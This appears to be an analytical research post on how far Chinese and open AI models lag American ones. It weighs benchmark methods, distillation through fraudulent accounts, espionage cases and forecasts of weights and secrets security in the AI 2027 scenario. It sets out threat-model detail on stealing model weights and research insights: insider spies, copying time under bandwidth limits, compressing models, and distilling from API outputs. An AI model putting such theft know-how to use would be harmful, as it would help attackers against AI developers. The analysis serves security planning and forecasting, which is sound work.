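The same benchmark scores can support a lag between open and closed models of four, six or more than eight months, depending on the method. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test favors the open model, and it gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI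 released eight and a half months apart.

The choice of test matters as much. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On public mathematics tests V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, but on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may make open models perform worse than they should. CAISI avoided that problem by running V4 Pro on cloud hardware it set up itself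 and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

A lag in months can also hide the size of a recent jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another composite index, the same as an American model only 3.4 months older. But by then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

The gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and the top American models depends on the skill being tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which covers the parts of a program that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the American frontier at hacking. The evaluators gave each model 41 known flaws in a browser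 component. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, and K3 managed none. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a model can catch up in coding and still be behind elsewhere.

It's also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking was 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, and has since narrowed. In *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) charts scores on a different hacking benchmark and finds a widening gap up to April 2026, although the scores come from several test set-ups that aren't fully comparable. He quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, saying that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Remler thinks the gap gets too much attention, because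 a Chinese model that can run a hacking campaign is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. That is a fair point about national security, but a takeoff forecast still needs an estimate of the lag.

### Open models, Chinese models and unreleased models

The lag between open and closed models differs from the lag between China and America. Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months for open models up to October 2025 and seven months for Chinese models since 2023. These averages cover much of the same period, and they differ partly because Meta, an American company, made many of the best early open models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took over a year to match GPT-4, and that the first to do so was Meta's Llama-3-405B.

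Chinese developers also keep some models closed. In Epoch AI's table for spring 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scores slightly below the open Kimi K2.6, so the best open model was probably also the best Chinese model then. But Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If they do, estimates based on open models will understate China's capabilities.

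Neither comparison covers models that a company keeps to itself. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it lists Google DeepMind's unreleased AI co-mathematician without a score. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. The error in the measured lag depends on the difference between the leader's and the follower's release delays. If the leader waits four months to release a finished model and the follower waits one, a four-month gap between their public releases means the follower is really seven months behind.

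### AI 2027's six months

AI 2027 predicted that DeepCent would be about six months behind in mid-2026, counting from when OpenBrain had a comparable model in the lab. The public lags in the table are mostly between four and eight months. If American labs hold their models a few months longer before release, the true lag would be six to eleven months. The prediction was therefore about right or slightly too short.

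When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, July 2026 corresponds to roughly February 2026 in the scenario. This hardly changes the comparison, because the scenario's range for late 2025 also centres on six months.

The match provides little evidence about theft, because DeepCent has leaked methods but no stolen model before 2027. No real developer is known to have used a stolen model, as DeepCent does from then on.

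Real Chinese companies have also stayed this close without pooling their chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. At ordinary rates of progress, a follower with the same algorithms and a tenth of the computing power would be ten months behind, but CAISI estimates that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is only about six months behind.

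Individual models show the same pattern. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores almost as well on the Capabilities Index, yet Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5. If algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, progress over those months would have cut the computation needed by a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of five to seven unexplained.

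Leaked methods could explain only part of this. Matching American companies' efficiency would account for about the factor of two already counted, unless those companies were improving much faster in private than the field as a whole. Moonshot may have found better methods of its own, trained its model to do well on the benchmarks, or copied from stronger models. The estimate may also be wrong, since Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

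### Distillation

Distillation is the most promising explanation for the rest, because it saves the follower work that the leader had to do. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

American companies have complained about rivals training on their models' outputs since at least January 2025, when OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing so. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

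Epoch AI assumes roughly 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected around 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil its own R1 into smaller models, so MiniMax would have had far more than enough to make a difference. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek look too few to explain its general position, although it could have collected more from other companies' models.

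DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, published in Nature in September 2025, it said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders have tried to trace copying by looking for words and phrases that models share. This method suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give it, partly because people have made similar suggestions about Anthropic training on DeepSeek's data.

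Anthropic cites some support from the Chinese side. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation a "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a way for them to avoid building their own data pipelines. Anthropic has a commercial interest, so its figures need independent confirmation, but few other organisations could produce such figures.

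A follower can keep distilling recent models as long as the leader keeps releasing them. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Distillation can't copy everything, though. As Epoch AI notes, strong reasoning usually also takes reinforcement learning in which the model practises on problems itself, and the follower has to build and run that training.

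Stolen weights would make distillation work better. In the strict sense, distillation trains a new model on the probability that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A customer usually sees only the token the teacher outputs, but a thief with the weights could compute all the probabilities.

K3's uneven results may be a sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the weak hacking scores. The public versions of American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, and the evaluators switched these off for their tests. Someone copying Claude through ordinary accounts would therefore get plenty of good web pages and few working exploits. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on hacking than overall. The two results may still be compatible, because GLM-5.2's closest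 match on hacking was Claude Opus 4.6, which came out before the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026.

### Staff moves, spies and stolen files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, while he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He took thousands of pages before Google noticed in December 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

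The case shows that an insider can take valuable documents for over a year without anyone noticing. The files described Google's AI chips, the supercomputers built from them and the software that runs those supercomputers, so they would have been most useful to someone building a datacentre. There is no public evidence that they improved a leading Chinese model, and the trade secrets in the case did not include a recipe for training one.

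The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

We can't estimate total leakage from these cases, because undetected spying and lawful job changes leave no court records. Job changes may favour America. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay.

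No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a competent thief would hide the theft and the victim might never know. If a Chinese company released a lightly disguised American model, it would probably appear to catch up overnight in everything, including hacking, and no Chinese company has made such a jump. A state that used a stolen model only for its own research would be much harder to detect.

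### Publication and rediscovery

The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek release their models' weights, and DeepSeek has published new methods such as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. American companies now publish more about safety and security testing but much less about how they train their models. Epoch AI can estimate the computation used to train Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 fairly confidently, but it has only a speculative estimate for GPT-5 and none for Anthropic's and Google's latest models. So in recent years, the leaders have probably learned more about detailed training methods from the followers' publications than the followers have from theirs.

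Followers have still reproduced unpublished work quickly once they knew it was possible. In late 2020, DeepMind revealed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately, but only outlined its method. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold took about half as much computation to train as AlphaFold 2.

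Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and several companies had their own versions within months. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI's Anson Ho has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the basic approach in about two weeks.

If followers can reproduce a breakthrough in two weeks to seven months from an outline and proof that it worked, they could stay within several months of the leader without spying. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They would need some experiments to make a leaked method work on their own systems, but a company that regularly received complete recipes would presumably need fewer.

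### What would separate the channels

A steady lag of a few months fits leakage, distillation and independent work about equally well. In all three cases, the follower has to train a new model after it learns about an advance, which Epoch AI suggests typically takes three months. Collecting answers from the leader's model, or getting a leaked or rediscovered method working, adds a few weeks, for a total of about four months.

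The most useful missing evidence is the date a leader first used a method in secret. Researchers could compare that date with the date of public release and the date the method appeared at a rival to see which event the rival was responding to.

| Channel | When the advance reaches the rival | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A few months after its first secret use, sometimes before the leader releases anything | Unexplained design choices identical to the leader's |
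| Distillation | A few months after the leader's release, never before it | The teacher's phrasing and mistakes |
| Reconstruction from a released product | A few months after the leader's release | The same ability from a different method |
| Independent work | At no fixed interval, and sometimes before the leader has it | Failed experiments and a visible line of earlier work |

The limited evidence on reasoning models suggests that DeepSeek followed OpenAI's public release of o1-preview rather than an earlier leak. Press reports of a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI, then called Q*, date from November 2023. DeepSeek's R1 came 14 months after those reports but only four months after o1-preview. If DeepSeek had received the method when OpenAI first had it working, R1 would probably have been ready sooner. One method isn't enough to settle the question, and DeepSeek might have known the idea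 for months before it had a base model good enough to use it on. Only the leading companies have the dates needed to repeat the comparison for many methods. They could disclose those dates a year or two later, when the methods were no longer worth protecting.

Another test of how much Chinese companies rely on distillation is already under way. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded in two American models from April 2026. One was Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, and the other was GPT-5.5, whose public version has safeguards. Those limits would have made the hacking skills hard to copy through distillation. If the four- to seven-month lag that AISI measured for earlier models holds, a Chinese model would match them between August and November 2026. If Chinese companies take much longer to catch up in hacking than in ordinary coding, that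 would suggest that distillation from public models explained much of how they had kept up before.

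## Which security forecast follows from each view

If a rival mainly needs the leader's weights, the leader has to stop one large theft, but if methods matter more, it has to stop small disclosures every month for as long as it wants to keep its lead. Dean forecasts security for weights and for secrets separately, but expects both to improve quickly in 2027, largely because China steals Agent-2 and the American government reacts. That forecast makes sense on the weights view, but it is less clear what would prompt anyone to act on the leakage view.

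### One theft in two months, or a kilobyte a month

RAND's 2024 scale grades a defence by the strongest attacker it can stop. Dean's levels also specify how much the attacker must be kept from stealing, and over what period. A company has weights security level 4 (WSL4), for example, if it has a 95% chance of stopping a level 4 attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service on a routine operation, from stealing its frontier weights in under two months. SSL4, the equivalent for research secrets, requires a 95% chance of stopping the same attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most useful kilobytes of the past month's research.

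Under these definitions, a company that fails the weights test once has lost the model. The secrets test covers new material each month, so passing it in June does not protect what researchers discover in July.

The weights test also depends on the size of the file. Dean expects frontier models to grow to 10 terabytes by April 2027 and then shrink to 5 by December, as better algorithms get more out of smaller models. A thief with two months to copy the weights would have to move 5 terabytes a month in April but only 2.5 in December, so a fixed limit on traffic leaving the datacentre would protect them about half as well by the end of the year. Model size doesn't affect how easy it is to move a kilobyte of secrets.

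He puts the difference in size at "around a million", but it should be two billion. The error understates his case that secrets are harder to protect than weights, but he doesn't calculate any security level from it. He also warns in a footnote against reading too much into bandwidth, because a company might direct its next security measures at secrets in particular.

| OpenBrain | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
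|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights security (WSL) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Secrets security (SSL) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Staff with privileged access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised staff | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A security level counts as reached only when it is fully met, so OpenBrain is still at SSL3 in August 2027. Staff have privileged access if they are authorised to see more than a tenth of the month's twenty most useful kilobytes. One of them could usually break the secrets test alone.

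### A theft that starts the clock

Dean sees little pressure on companies to improve security in 2025, because their researchers work faster with broad access to the weights and DeepSeek was already giving away models close to the frontier. He puts companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in December 2024, mainly because he assumes that around 1,000 employees at each could interact with the weights, though he thinks Google might already have been at WSL3. He expects the pressure to grow in 2026, once models noticeably speed up research, and OpenBrain to reach WSL3 that year.

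WSL3 doesn't stop China from stealing Agent-2 in early 2027. Dean expects the American government to learn of the theft within a month and to help OpenBrain reach WSL5 about 12 months after it reached WSL3.

Those 12 months seem to start in December 2026, before the theft. If the government starts its effort only when it learns of the theft, in about March 2027, it has nine months to reach WSL5 by December, and a full 12 months would end in March 2028. But Dean says the effort is only partly a response to the theft, since OpenBrain's models are also becoming more valuable, so some of the work could have started earlier.

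On the weights view, even reaching WSL5 in December 2027 is too late, because Agent-2 exists in January 2027 and only WSL5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by a state like China. To be ready in time, OpenBrain would have had to start a 12-month effort around January 2026, when Agent-1 was only beginning to speed up research and the company was still at SL2. The theft leads to better security, but only in time to protect later models.

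A theft would also be a much clearer warning than a leak. Dean doesn't expect American companies to change their office and staff security much in 2026, even though by his count 20 compromised employees have access to OpenBrain's secrets at the end of that year. The number of people with access then falls from 2,000 to 300 in four months, because the government gets involved and AI takes over much of the research. If China had relied on leaks instead of stealing Agent-2, automation would still have reduced the number of people who needed access, but the government might have gotten involved later, and SSL5 might have come later too.

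Dean's timetable for secrets looks optimistic under the leakage view. A rival that is doing well from quiet leaks has a reason not to attempt a theft that could end those leaks.

The compute view also depends on SSL5, even though it seems to make both security dates less important than chip controls. In a fast takeoff, a follower with half the chips and all the same algorithms would be only about nine days behind, so a leader that wanted its chips to give it a lead of months would still have to stop the leaks.

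### When the last leak stops

Dean has OpenBrain reaching SSL5 in December 2027 in his table but in 2028 in his text. In the text, the last spy loses access as the number of privileged staff falls from 200 to 100, and OpenBrain then spends three to six more months relocating researchers and isolating their networks before it reaches SSL5.

The forecast dates for SSL5 may differ by only a few months. The last spy is in place until August 2027, and counting three to six months from then puts SSL5 between November 2027 and February 2028. Counting from December, when the staff is down to 100, puts it between March and June 2028. On the leakage view, those few months matter a lot, because at OpenBrain's December multiplier of 1,000, a month of research is worth 83 years at the unaided human pace, before allowing for diminishing returns.

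It is also doubtful that cutting the staff to 100 would remove every spy. In a poll that Dean cites, security professionals gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after selection to avoid this. If each researcher is equally and independently likely to be compromised, each has a 0.36% chance of being compromised, and the chance of at least one among 100 is still 30%. Reducing that 30% to 5% would require each researcher's chance to fall to about one in 2,000.

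A spy on the staff might not leak anything, because surveillance could catch them or stop them from passing information on. Dean expects superhuman AI to do much of this surveillance. SSL5 therefore depends heavily on whether AI surveillance can stop an insider who has memorized a page of text from repeating it to someone outside.

### What the workshop polls can show

The polls come from two FAR.Labs sessions. At the first, a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants answered:

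- 21 of them (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Two disagreed.
- 17 (63%) agreed that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped.
- 15 (56%) rejected the idea that SL5 could be achieved in under six months, even if the government made AI security its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion.

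The 51% estimate for a spy comes from a smaller session held over Zoom in January 2025. It had ten participants and a 90% response rate, so perhaps only nine people answered. The same people gave a 32% chance of a spy among 200 researchers on a Chinese project.

The 27 respondents weren't a random sample of security professionals. People who attend an AI security workshop probably take the threat more seriously than most of their colleagues, and surveying more people like them wouldn't correct for that. Even with a random sample of 27, the true level of agreement about state theft could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 89%. The 78% is the share of respondents who called a theft likely, not the probability of one. The question also didn't mention China or 2027.

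The 51% is even less precise. Dean publishes only the average, but if individual answers typically differed from it by 25 percentage points, the uncertainty would be about 18 points either way. The gap between the American and Chinese figures is somewhat more precise, because the same people answered both questions.

Dean's predicted dates are mostly his own judgement, with little direct support from the polls. On average, the January group gave a 41.5% chance that a cluster the size of OpenAI's Stargate project would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted this upwards to get WSL5 around the end of 2027. He also raised the group's 46.9% chance that the government would discover a 2027 theft in under a month. His reason is that progress is faster and the government more involved in the scenario, which is fair, since the participants weren't asked to assume a takeoff.

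The estimate of 12 months to WSL5 has somewhat better support. The January group gave a 32.8% chance that the government, after discovering the theft of a strong hacking model, would urgently intervene to bring security up to SL5 within six months. If the monthly chance of success stayed constant, the cumulative chance would reach 50% after about ten and a half months.

### RAND's levels for insights

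Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what protection at each level might involve, but don't forecast when anyone will achieve it. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in May 2025 and ten remotely, and interviewed eight experts in more depth. They list 44 ways to obtain insights without authorisation. Of these, 38 come from RAND's work on weights, and the other six arise mostly because people can see, overhear and repeat ideas. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away by accident. They also thought that some methods would work even for amateurs, because those methods depend on the defender's mistakes.

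Their insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same five classes of attacker as Dean's SSL, but they define the levels less exactly. ISL4 should "likely" stop most routine state operations, and ISL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most top-priority ones. They set no probability or number of kilobytes, and they cite Dean's supplement as an example of the quantitative approach they chose not to take. A company could therefore reach ISL5 and still fail Dean's test for SSL5.

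Their main defence is compartmentalization, dividing research into parts and limiting who can see each one. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive work to people who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with technical controls, and ISL4 separates them with encryption. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

Dean also expects OpenBrain to compartmentalize its staff, but he measures the result by how many people know the secrets. Compartmentalization also reduces how much each of them knows. His test allows a leak of up to one kilobyte, so if no employee knew more than one kilobyte of the month's ten best, a single spy couldn't make OpenBrain fail the test. OpenBrain could then reach SSL5 without finding every spy.

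This would be hard in practice, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. AI systems could combine the ideas for them, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with broad access might reveal material from one compartment to an employee in another. In a company where AIs do most of the research, a spy might learn more by asking an AI than by talking to colleagues.

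Research becomes harder at the higher levels. ISL3 imposes noticeable restrictions, but no more than defence contractors already accept. At ISL4, employees face limits on foreign travel and remote work, have their publications reviewed and must report certain relationships. At ISL5, they can work on sensitive insights only at isolated, physically protected sites, and might have to live there. The rules apply even when a critical system is down.

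The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary against the strongest attackers and that it would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it for a particular company. The earlier arithmetic gives a rough way to decide, because leaking a share $s$ of the leader's progress narrows the gap each month by as much as slowing the leader's research by a fraction $s$. If a tenth of OpenBrain's progress was leaking, stopping the leaks would increase its lead only if the security measures slowed its research by less than a tenth. The acceptable slowdown would be smaller if DeepCent would have found some of those insights anyway.

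Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that the secure facilities needed for ISL5 can take years to build and accredit. That is hard to reconcile with OpenBrain going from SSL2 to SSL5 in 12 months, unless it started building before the theft or AI greatly speeds up the work. In AI 2027, China starts early, planning secure offices and housing for its researchers from mid-2026. Dean accordingly puts DeepCent's secrets security at 4.4 in August 2027, ahead of OpenBrain's 3.9.

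### Why China steals only once

Some readers of AI 2027 have found it implausible that China steals Agent-2 but not Agent-3 or Agent-4. China might stop after Agent-2 mainly because OpenBrain and the government can quickly make another theft slower and more expensive, and because China is only two or three months behind and so has less to gain.

Stealing Agent-2 closed a six-month lag, which equaled about one year of progress at the human pace. Closing a two-month lag in August 2027 would gain about 2.6 years of progress at that pace. The second theft would therefore be worth more than the first if China could copy the new model instantly, so the argument about gain looks weak at first.

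China can't copy the model instantly, which makes the argument much stronger. In the scenario, OpenBrain closes many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its datacentres, so stealing a 10-terabyte model would take more than three months. If China starts in August and finishes in November, it gets OpenBrain's August model. But if DeepCent has stayed two months behind, its own models have already reached OpenBrain's September level by then. Another theft is worthwhile only if copying the file takes less time than the follower's calendar lag.

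So the two-month limit in Dean's definition of WSL is about right for a rival two months behind. A theft that takes longer would give the rival almost nothing it didn't already have.

The protection weakens if models get smaller. If copying 10 terabytes takes three months, the 8-terabyte August model would take 2.4 months and the 5-terabyte December model 1.5 months. If China could compress the August model to half its size, copying it would take 1.2 months, and China would gain about three weeks on OpenBrain. More connections or a larger operation would also shorten the time, but in the scenario American intelligence is confident that it would notice China preparing a larger operation.

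China might also get more than one chance to steal model weights. In *Dave Banerjee's shortform*, Banerjee accepts that attackers might get only one chance, but he wouldn't be surprised if they got many, because security is hard. A second theft before OpenBrain closed the connections would have been especially valuable, since Agent-3 was already in use in March.

### Copying what reinforcement learning added

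Dean's two measures, WSL and SSL, cover the theft of model weights and of the month's ten best kilobytes of research. Neither directly measures the theft of a model's answers. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously with reinforcement learning, and a rival with enough of Agent-2's answers could distil some of the gains from that training into its own model.

The text needed to distil a model is much smaller than the model itself. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1, or roughly 16 gigabytes of text. If a limit on outgoing traffic made stealing 10 terabytes take three months, moving 16 gigabytes would still take only about three and a half hours, so such limits do very little to stop distillation.

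One reply is that a company able to keep a single kilobyte from leaking could certainly protect 16 gigabytes. If OpenBrain reaches SSL5 in December 2027, it should have stopped insiders from stealing its answers. The omission would therefore affect the forecast mostly between the theft in February and the end of the year, though that is when DeepCent's position is decided.

The reply doesn't cover the answers that OpenBrain sells to customers. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, and a rival could train on that model's outputs without breaching OpenBrain's internal security. The rival would see the model's finished answers but not its internal reasoning, which is no longer in words.

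How much this weakens the forecast depends on where a model's abilities come from. If most come from the initial training of a very large model, distilling the reinforcement learning gives a rival only a modest improvement. If most come from reinforcement learning, DeepCent could start with its stolen copy of Agent-2 and add much of what made Agent-3 better. That would give it many of the benefits of stealing weights a second time, and OpenBrain's progress to WSL4 in mid-2027 would be worth much less.

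Stealing a model's weights can also expose research secrets. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that weights alone reveal little about how to do the research, unless the developer has trained the model on internal documents or keeps training it as it works. A thief could then ask the model about the methods. Agent-2 fits the second case because it keeps training, with new weights every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also hold that insights can't be protected unless the weights are adequately protected, so OpenBrain can't reach SSL5 much before WSL5.

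### What companies have promised

A company's promise to protect its model weights may not cover theft by the people best placed to steal them. In May 2025, Anthropic announced protections under ASL-3, the third level of its safety policy. Greenblatt pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform* that eight days before the announcement, the company had narrowed the level's requirements to exclude theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't so sure, because the company hadn't explained what counted as such a system or how many employees could get access to one.

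On RAND's scale, SL3 requires protection against insiders with significant access, and Dean thinks they are the main reason it is difficult to reach. A company could therefore meet the May 2025 version of ASL-3 and still fall short of WSL3. Dean forecasts that OpenBrain will be at WSL3 by December 2026, so this exception concerns one of the first steps in his timetable.

The available evidence on the security of insights is expert judgement, not a specific promise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers of proprietary AI may already have the measures for ISL1 and ISL2, which are mostly ordinary good practice. This is consistent with Dean's estimate of SSL2 for 2026, although neither comes from an audit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think companies could start on ISL3 now, and that any company that might eventually need ISL5 should begin planning its facilities and staff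 vetting years in advance.
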